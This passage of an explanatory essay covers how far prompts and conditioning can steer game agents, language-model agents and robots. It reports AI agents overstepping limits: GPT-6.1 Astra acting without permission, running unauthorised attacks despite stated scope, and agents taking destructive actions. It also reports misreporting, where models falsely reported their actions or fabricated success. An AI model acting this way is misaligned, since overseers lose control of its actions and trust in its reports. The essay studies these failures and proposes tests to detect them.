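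Matching the partner can lock in a poor strategy. If the partner sits deep, a perfectly adaptive agent sits deep too and earns 2, although 3 was possible. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter account of TALENTS, suggests that future agents could influence partners towards better strategies. Sheng and Paleja developed a method with this aim, influence-based team steering, in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026).

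They first trained five teams to cook together in different ways, rewarding actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. Paying agents directly for handing items over had worked badly, because in some runs they simply passed things back and forth. A second network learned to read the last 20 steps of play and estimate how much they resembled each of the five teams. If p(m) is the estimated probability of team *m* and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

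Q = p(1)S(1) + p(2)S(2) + … + p(5)S(5)

In training, the agent earned a bonus whenever Q was higher ten steps later. In a simplified case with two patterns, pressing together scores 1 and sitting deep together scores 0.6. If play looks 20 percent like pressing and 80 percent like sitting deep, Q is 0.68. If ten steps later it looks 70 percent like pressing and 30 percent like sitting deep, Q is 0.88, and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.20 rise.

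At run time, the bonus no longer applies, and the agent conditions its actions on a numerical summary of the team's recent play. The agent computes this summary itself, so nobody asks the human partners which pattern they want. The probabilities for the five teams always add up to 1, even if the current play resembles none of them. An unfamiliar team can also produce a summary unlike any in training, which makes the agent's response hard to predict.

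Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten played with it one-to-one, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two humans and one machine. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, the one-to-one teams averaged 251 points with the agent, against 217 and 174 with two earlier methods. In a three-player version of Forced Coordination, the corresponding averages were 479, 435 and 423. They report significant differences only in these two of the six settings. They left TALENTS out of the comparison because it uses ready-made high-level actions, so whether their agent or TALENTS works better with people remains open.

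The agent may have raised scores simply by cooking better, so higher scores do not prove that it changed how people played. The participants trusted machine teammates less than human ones. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the learned patterns may not include the kinds of cooperation people would prefer.

### What people want from a controllable partner

Players in these experiments had no control over their partner's strategy. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained Overcooked agents with style rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating dishes and delivering them, and let people choose their partner's strategy.

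In the first study, 59 people played with such an agent without seeing its controls, which the researchers had set to neutral. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, teams delivered more dishes with this agent than with one trained only against copies of itself, and people mostly preferred the conditioned agent there too. Training under many conditions seems to have made the agent a better partner even when nobody used the controls.

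In the second study, 116 people played three rounds with each of three partners. With the controllable partner, they could set two behaviours, "delivering dishes" and "onions in pot", to encourage, neutral or discourage. With another partner, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the remaining one, the settings were hidden. They then picked a partner for a final round, and repeated all this in a second kitchen. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher they rated the controllable partner for the same number of dishes delivered.

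| Compared with a partner whose settings were | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Visible but fixed | no difference | +0.94 | +0.83 |

The second row also depends on the assumption that people thought both partners followed their settings equally well. Seeing the settings was enough to make a partner predictable, while being able to choose them made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. In that comparison, each extra dish delivered added 0.64 to the effectiveness rating, so control raised the rating about as much as one and a half extra dishes. When people could choose their partner for the final round, the controllable one was the most common choice in every kitchen.

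People rated the partner lower when they felt it had strayed from its settings, and their ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment dropped more if they had chosen those settings themselves. The same people judged whether the partner had strayed and rated it, so a general dislike of the partner could explain some of the link.

McDonald and Gonzalez do not report that control raised scores. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this to mean that people were willing to give up some performance for a predictable partner. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations, so many may not have known which scored best.

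### What the operator controls

Participants in the second study had an advantage over a football manager because they were also playing. A participant who discouraged the partner from delivering dishes could deliver them instead. In the coordination game, this is like setting the agent to *press* and then pressing alongside it, which earns 3 every time because the person who chose the setting also makes the matching move.

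A manager can choose the strategy label but can't control the partner or the opponents, so the same label can lead to different results. With TALENTS or influence-based steering, the human doesn't choose the label either. The designers' training data and scores determine which partner types the agent distinguishes and which team patterns it favours. The human partner may get better results but have less say over the strategy. For example, the agent could push the team to press when the person wants to defend deep, because pressing scored higher in training.

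The same uncertainty would remain if someone specified a defender's every action instead of choosing a label, because μ would still be in the formula. But an operator can also write a specification for the team, such as "both press or both sit deep", so that every mismatch counts as a failure. Checking only that the agent follows *press* would not reveal a mismatch. Satisfying the team specification still requires some way to direct the partner, reach an agreement with it, or respond in time when it switches strategy.

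## Steering more capable systems by instructions and prompts

Anyone can type "both press or both sit deep" to a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, but no slider in Tencent's football system can express it. Developers train these networks to predict text. Many companies run them as agents, programs in which the model chooses actions such as opening a file or sending a message. Roboticists also build policies on them that turn sentences into movements. The prompt, the text the model receives before it responds, takes the place of the condition *z*. The weights stay fixed while the model processes the prompt, so premise 1 still holds, but the other premises need testing again.

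### When the condition is a sentence

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt *P* and a request *x*, the probability that it produces the answer y₁, y₂, … is

π(y|P,x) = π(y₁|P,x) × π(y₂|P,x,y₁) × …

In a language model, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. The football policy receives its style parameters as a separate input at every step, whereas a prompt is only the beginning of a growing text. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) points out that a transformer, the type of network these models use, has no separation between the instructions, the user's input and its own response.

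A language model learns its repertoire from text that includes letters, computer programs and legal arguments. Its designers didn't write a reward for each thing it can do, and they didn't need to foresee everything users would want. This weakens premise 3.

An operator can also convey far more with a sentence than with a label. The language model LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token can convey up to 15 bits. Two tokens are enough to give each of the 1,048,576 policies in the ten-state world a unique name. But different prompts don't always produce different behaviour. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got only 24,426 distinct completions.

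Designers can also turn this open input back into a small menu. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses adjustable weights for persona, dialogue history and retrieved evidence to steer debates among three small language models. Each weight runs from 0 to 2, but the program converts it to one of three written instructions, so 1.3 and 2 produce the same instruction. With three optional templates for the reply, the operator has 3 × 3³ = 81 settings, or about 6 bits. The settings did change how the agents rebutted each other and used evidence.

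A prompt can contain examples as well as instructions. Someone who pastes in three letters with replies they liked can get a reply to a fourth letter in the same style, without any change to the model's weights. Among the earlier systems, AlphaStar comes closest to this, with a strategy input taken from a recorded game. If examples in a prompt can teach a network something new, the set of behaviours a prompt can reach may extend well beyond what the network learned in training.

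### What a prompt can change inside a network

Theorists have studied this question through attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every available token. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Petrov and colleagues analysed what happens when someone puts extra material, a prefix, in front of the input. The prefix can be ordinary words. It can also be a soft prompt, a list of numbers that a program adjusts directly and that need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning, the most powerful version, inserts such numbers at every layer. For a prefix of length one, if α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and *v* is the prefix's value, then

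new share of a token = (1 − α) × old share

new output = αv + (1 − α) × old output

Suppose one word gets 80 percent of the attention and another gets 20 percent, and their values are 10 and 0. The output is 8. Adding a prefix that gets half the attention and has a value of −4 reduces the words' shares to 40 and 10 percent and the output to 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 8 = 2. The first word still gets four times as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio in the layer where it acts. A prefix can change what the next layer attends to, though less freely than retraining can.

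Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained to process lists of numbers. They tuned a prefix for a particular task and kept the weights fixed.

| Tasks in training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort either way, add 1, or add 2 | Sort in descending order | 90% |
| Sort either way, add 1, or add 2 | Sort in ascending order, then add 1 | 93% |
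| Sort either way, add 1, or add 2 | Count how often each number occurs | 1% |

The network trained only to sort in ascending order attended to small numbers first, and no prefix could reverse this. Retraining all its weights raised its accuracy on descending sorts to 85 percent. The counting task wasn't too hard to learn either, since adjusting as many parameters in a smaller network's weights as the prefix contained gave 92 percent accuracy, while the prefix gave 0 percent.

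Without a prefix, a network trained on four tasks had nothing to indicate which one the user wanted, and it performed each about a quarter of the time. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer works on all four in parallel and the prefix pushes later layers towards one result. On this account, the prefix almost literally selects a task. The 93 percent for sorting and adding also fits the evidence from Sony's combat agent that a condition can combine practised skills. However, these are toy networks, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

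*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a related limit on learning from examples. It treats the prompt as evidence that updates what the network learned in training, much as a requested score re-weights recorded actions in a score-conditioned policy. Its example is a predictor trained on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the best prediction of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

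Suppose an operator uses this predictor on coins that land heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with both kinds equally common. After one head, the right prediction is 0.68 and the predictor gives 0.67. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is 0.80 and the predictor gives 0.92. The operator can add practice tosses to the prompt, with as many heads as tails so that the prediction before any real toss stays at 0.5. Adding three of each improves the prediction after ten heads to 0.78 but worsens the prediction after one head to 0.56. The predictor learns from the examples, but only in the way it was trained to. The paper found that soft prompts improved predictions without removing this limit.

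### What a prompt can do in principle

A few months after their first paper, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a seemingly opposite result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* shows that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any accuracy, given the right prefix.

The prefix works as a set of control points. Each point has a position pₖ on the sphere and a value vₖ, and for an input *x* the output is

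Σ exp(λ x·pₖ) vₖ / Σ exp(λ x·pₖ)

The product x·pₖ is largest when x is close to pₖ, so nearby points count most, and more so as λ grows. If a circle has a point with value 1 at the top and one with value 0 at the bottom, an input 60 degrees from the top gives an output of 0.73 with λ = 1 and 0.99995 with λ = 10. With enough points and a large enough λ, the prefix can produce any smooth pattern of outputs.

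The prefix may have to be enormous. The length proven sufficient grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and *m* is the dimension of the sphere. With m = 8, halving the permitted error multiplies that length by more than 10¹¹³, although shorter prefixes may work in practice.

The two results are compatible because Petrov and colleagues chose the fixed weights in the second one to suit the proof. In that network, the attention head looks up an answer stored in the prefix, so it never needs a different pattern of attention over the user's input. The sorting network had no such mechanism because it had been trained only to sort in ascending order. The proof therefore shows that a prefix can make some network do anything, but not that it can do so with any given trained network.

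*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar result for programs, showing that one finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Like an ordinary computer, this transformer was built to follow programs.

Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a suitable soft prompt can make a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a wide class of functions. The prompted network behaves like a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, with the nearest counting most. The result is an exception to premise 2, since no training shaped the network. But the prompt has to contain the whole behaviour, so its writer is in the same position as an operator who chooses the label separately in every state of the ten-state world.

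Operators usually write prompts in words, and the limits on these prompts are tighter. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made of real tokens, with lengths that grow at most polynomially with the length of the answers. They proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer has prompts that can bring out every possible set of answers with a small error. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is also NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and a good prompt may be very hard to find even when one exists.

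Yu and colleagues also proved that once an answer is long enough, a much shorter prompt has almost no effect on the network's average prediction error per token. The proof compares predictions of each token given all the correct tokens before it. "Answer in French" can still control a long reply, because once the reply has begun in French, the earlier text makes more French likely. The earlier text may not reinforce an instruction such as "never delete a file", because pages of ordinary work don't repeat it.

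### Agents with many instructions

Language-model agents often follow only part of a detailed instruction. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, such as a minimum length for an abstract or a ban on internet access. The researchers checked some constraints with code and others with a language model. The best model met 59.8 percent of the constraints, and no model followed more than 27.2 percent of the instructions in full.

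A model that met each constraint independently 59.8 percent of the time would fully follow an instruction with 12 constraints only 0.2 percent of the time. The actual rate is much higher, partly because failures cluster in certain instructions and partly because some instructions have far fewer constraints. GPT-4o met 58.5 percent of these constraints but scored 87.0 on an older test with short artificial instructions. Operators who rely on results from short prompts can therefore be too confident about long ones.

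The models in AGENTIF date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which failed about one scenario in four in the best setup. That test measured success at whole tasks, which depends on more than following instructions. Changing the software framework around a model moved its score by only 2 or 3 points, which suggests that most of the failures came from the model. Performance also dropped sharply in longer exchanges.

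Other work links such drops to instructions losing their effect. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, web agents that succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time on short tasks fell below 10 percent when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents still had access to the relevant text, but they mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) identifies a more dangerous version, in which an agent resumes a task and no longer follows a safety constraint stated earlier, even though no one has attacked the system. The football policy can't lose its instruction this way, because it receives the same style parameters at every step.

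### Robots that repeat practised motions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, so it is a policy conditioned on a sentence. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test reuses the training tasks, with only slight changes to the starting positions of objects.

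A harder version of the standard test changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5 were each tested on it with 50 attempts per task. Scores that had been above 90 percent on the standard test fell sharply, in some cases to zero, when objects moved or the task changed slightly. OpenVLA and pi0 almost always failed once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The newer pi0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

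In several demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it made nearly the same movement as before. In another scene, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do one then the other. A system that has learned two skills therefore may not be able to combine them, although Sony's agent and the number-sorting networks managed some combinations.

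Training explains part of this. If a scene always appeared with the same instruction during training, a network could learn the right movement from the picture alone and ignore the words. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes a group of LIBERO tasks in which only the goal changes, while the objects and layout stay fixed. A robot that ignored its instructions could not do well on that group. The salad-dressing tests are therefore evidence that these robots can ignore instructions in particular scenes, not that they never use language.

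A more direct test keeps the scene the same but names a different target object in the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that the models tested this way failed to adapt and almost always carried out the original action on the original object. Newer robots may do better, especially if their training pairs the same scene with many instructions. But being able to type any instruction doesn't by itself let a user specify any behaviour, because training still determines which differences between instructions affect what the robot does.

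### How capability affects the premises

Premise 1 remains true of the network in more capable models, but it limits the operator less, because an agent that can write and run programs can do things its network could not do directly. Premise 2 needs its exception for prompts that contain the whole behaviour, though that exception matters little to an operator who types ordinary sentences. Premise 3 is much weaker for ordinary tasks, because an operator who wants a summary, a spreadsheet or code probably wants something in the reachable set. That set is wider in more capable models, but it also contains behaviour that nobody wants. Petrov and colleagues (2023) suggest that when users get forbidden answers with specially constructed prompts, safety training has masked the underlying skill rather than removed it.

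Premise 4 becomes more important for the same reason. Suppose an operator asks an agent to update a customer list, but the agent can't access one of the files. A weak agent would stop, while a stronger one could ask for permission, find an old copy, or use a colleague's password it found in another folder. The instruction doesn't mention passwords, but that omission does no harm until an agent is able to use one.

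The chance of such a violation is

P(violation) = P(able) × P(does it, if able)

Greater capability lets an agent take the shortcut in more cases, and better judgement makes it less likely to do so when it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak agent can take the shortcut in 5 percent of cases and does so half the time when it can. It then violates the operator's wishes in 2.5 percent of cases. If a stronger agent can take the shortcut in 80 percent of cases and does so only a tenth of the time, it violates them in 8 percent of cases. The operator is worse off even though the stronger agent's judgement is five times as good. To match the weak agent's rate, the stronger agent would have to take the shortcut only about 3 percent of the time when it can.

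Longer tasks have a similar effect, and people give them to the more capable agents. If an agent respects the operator's limits in 99.9 percent of its steps, and the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a violation 90 percent of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37 percent of the time.

The argument fails if judgement improves fast enough, and it may well improve as systems become more capable. AGENTIF gives slight evidence against assuming this, though only from one pair of old models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 followed 19.9 percent of instructions in full, and the 70-billion-parameter version, almost nine times as large, followed 20.9 percent.

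### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done.

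Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope. This fits the argument about premise 4, because a model that gives up at the first obstacle seldom reaches the point where it could exceed its authority.

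The case shows that a new version of a model can be better at completing tasks and worse at respecting limits. It can't show how often this happens, and the press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. They also don't describe the prompts, so it is unclear whether users had stated the limits or the model was supposed to infer them. OpenAI has not yet established what caused the regression. It never deployed the model, so the case involves no customers and is evidence that testing before release can catch bad execution.

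The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even after the instructions had said that anything not listed was out of scope. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so these rates don't predict what users of the released product would see.

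Runs with an explicit limit go beyond premise 4 as it applied to football, where a manager who says "sit deep" hasn't mentioned fouls. In these runs the operator stated the limit and the model still crossed it, so a prompt may not ensure that the model follows even the instructions it contains.

### Whether understanding intent fills the gaps

An opponent of the argument can say that language models, unlike trained football policies, have learned from an enormous record of how people give and interpret instructions. A model asked to book a cheap flight doesn't need a rule against stealing a credit card, and if the dates are unclear it can ask. On this view, premise 4 is true but harmless, because training has linked ordinary sentences to most of what operators care about, including things they never say.

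AGENTIF provides some support for this. In some of its instructions, the operator conveys a requirement only through examples that follow it. Most of the stronger models met about 80 percent or more of these implied constraints, and the best met 87 percent. They met only 35 to 41 percent of constraints that applied under a stated condition, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword". Inferring what someone wants from examples was evidently not the hardest part. The implied constraints may also have been easier for other reasons, such as involving formats that a model can copy.

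The tests of GPT-6 Astra are evidence against the opponent's assumption that a model will follow an instruction if it understands it. The institute found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Understanding the instruction better would not have helped in those runs, because the model had already identified the limit.

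Better understanding probably fills most gaps in instructions for everyday use, where the convenient way to do a task is also acceptable. It is least dependable where a forbidden method would work better than the permitted ones. Those are also the cases where training for task success can reward a violation, as it would reward a football team for fouling to prevent goals.

### What an operator needs besides a prompt

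When a prompt can't bring out the desired behaviour, someone has to change the training. But retraining can erase other skills, which a prompt can't do because it leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining the sorting network on descending lists raised its accuracy on them from 0 to 85 percent, but lowered its accuracy on ascending lists from 91 to 0 percent. Anyone who retrains a model to respect a limit therefore also has to check that its other behaviour is intact.

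Testing has to cover execution as well as adherence, because a successful outcome can hide bad methods. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined what agents had done in runs that counted as solved. Some had taken irreversible, destructive actions, and a recurring group had fabricated their success. The failures in these experiments suggest some fairly simple tests:

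| Test | What it checks | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the scene and change the instruction | Adherence | The system repeats a practised behaviour |
| State a limit, add other work, then resume the task | Adherence | The limit no longer has any effect |
| Compare the agent's actions with its permissions | Execution | The agent succeeded by forbidden means |
| Compare the agent's report with a record of its actions | Execution | The report is false |

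An operator who adjusts a prompt until it passes a set of tests needs new tests to find out how good the prompt is. Yu and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough for the measured success rate of every prompt up to a given length to be close to its true value. For prompts of up to 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, their formula gives about 850,000 examples to get within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. For a single prompt that the operator fixes before testing, a standard statistical bound gives 185.

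Detecting rare violations requires many tests. An agent that exceeds its authority once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 independent tests without a violation. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 tests, and the test tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will later do.
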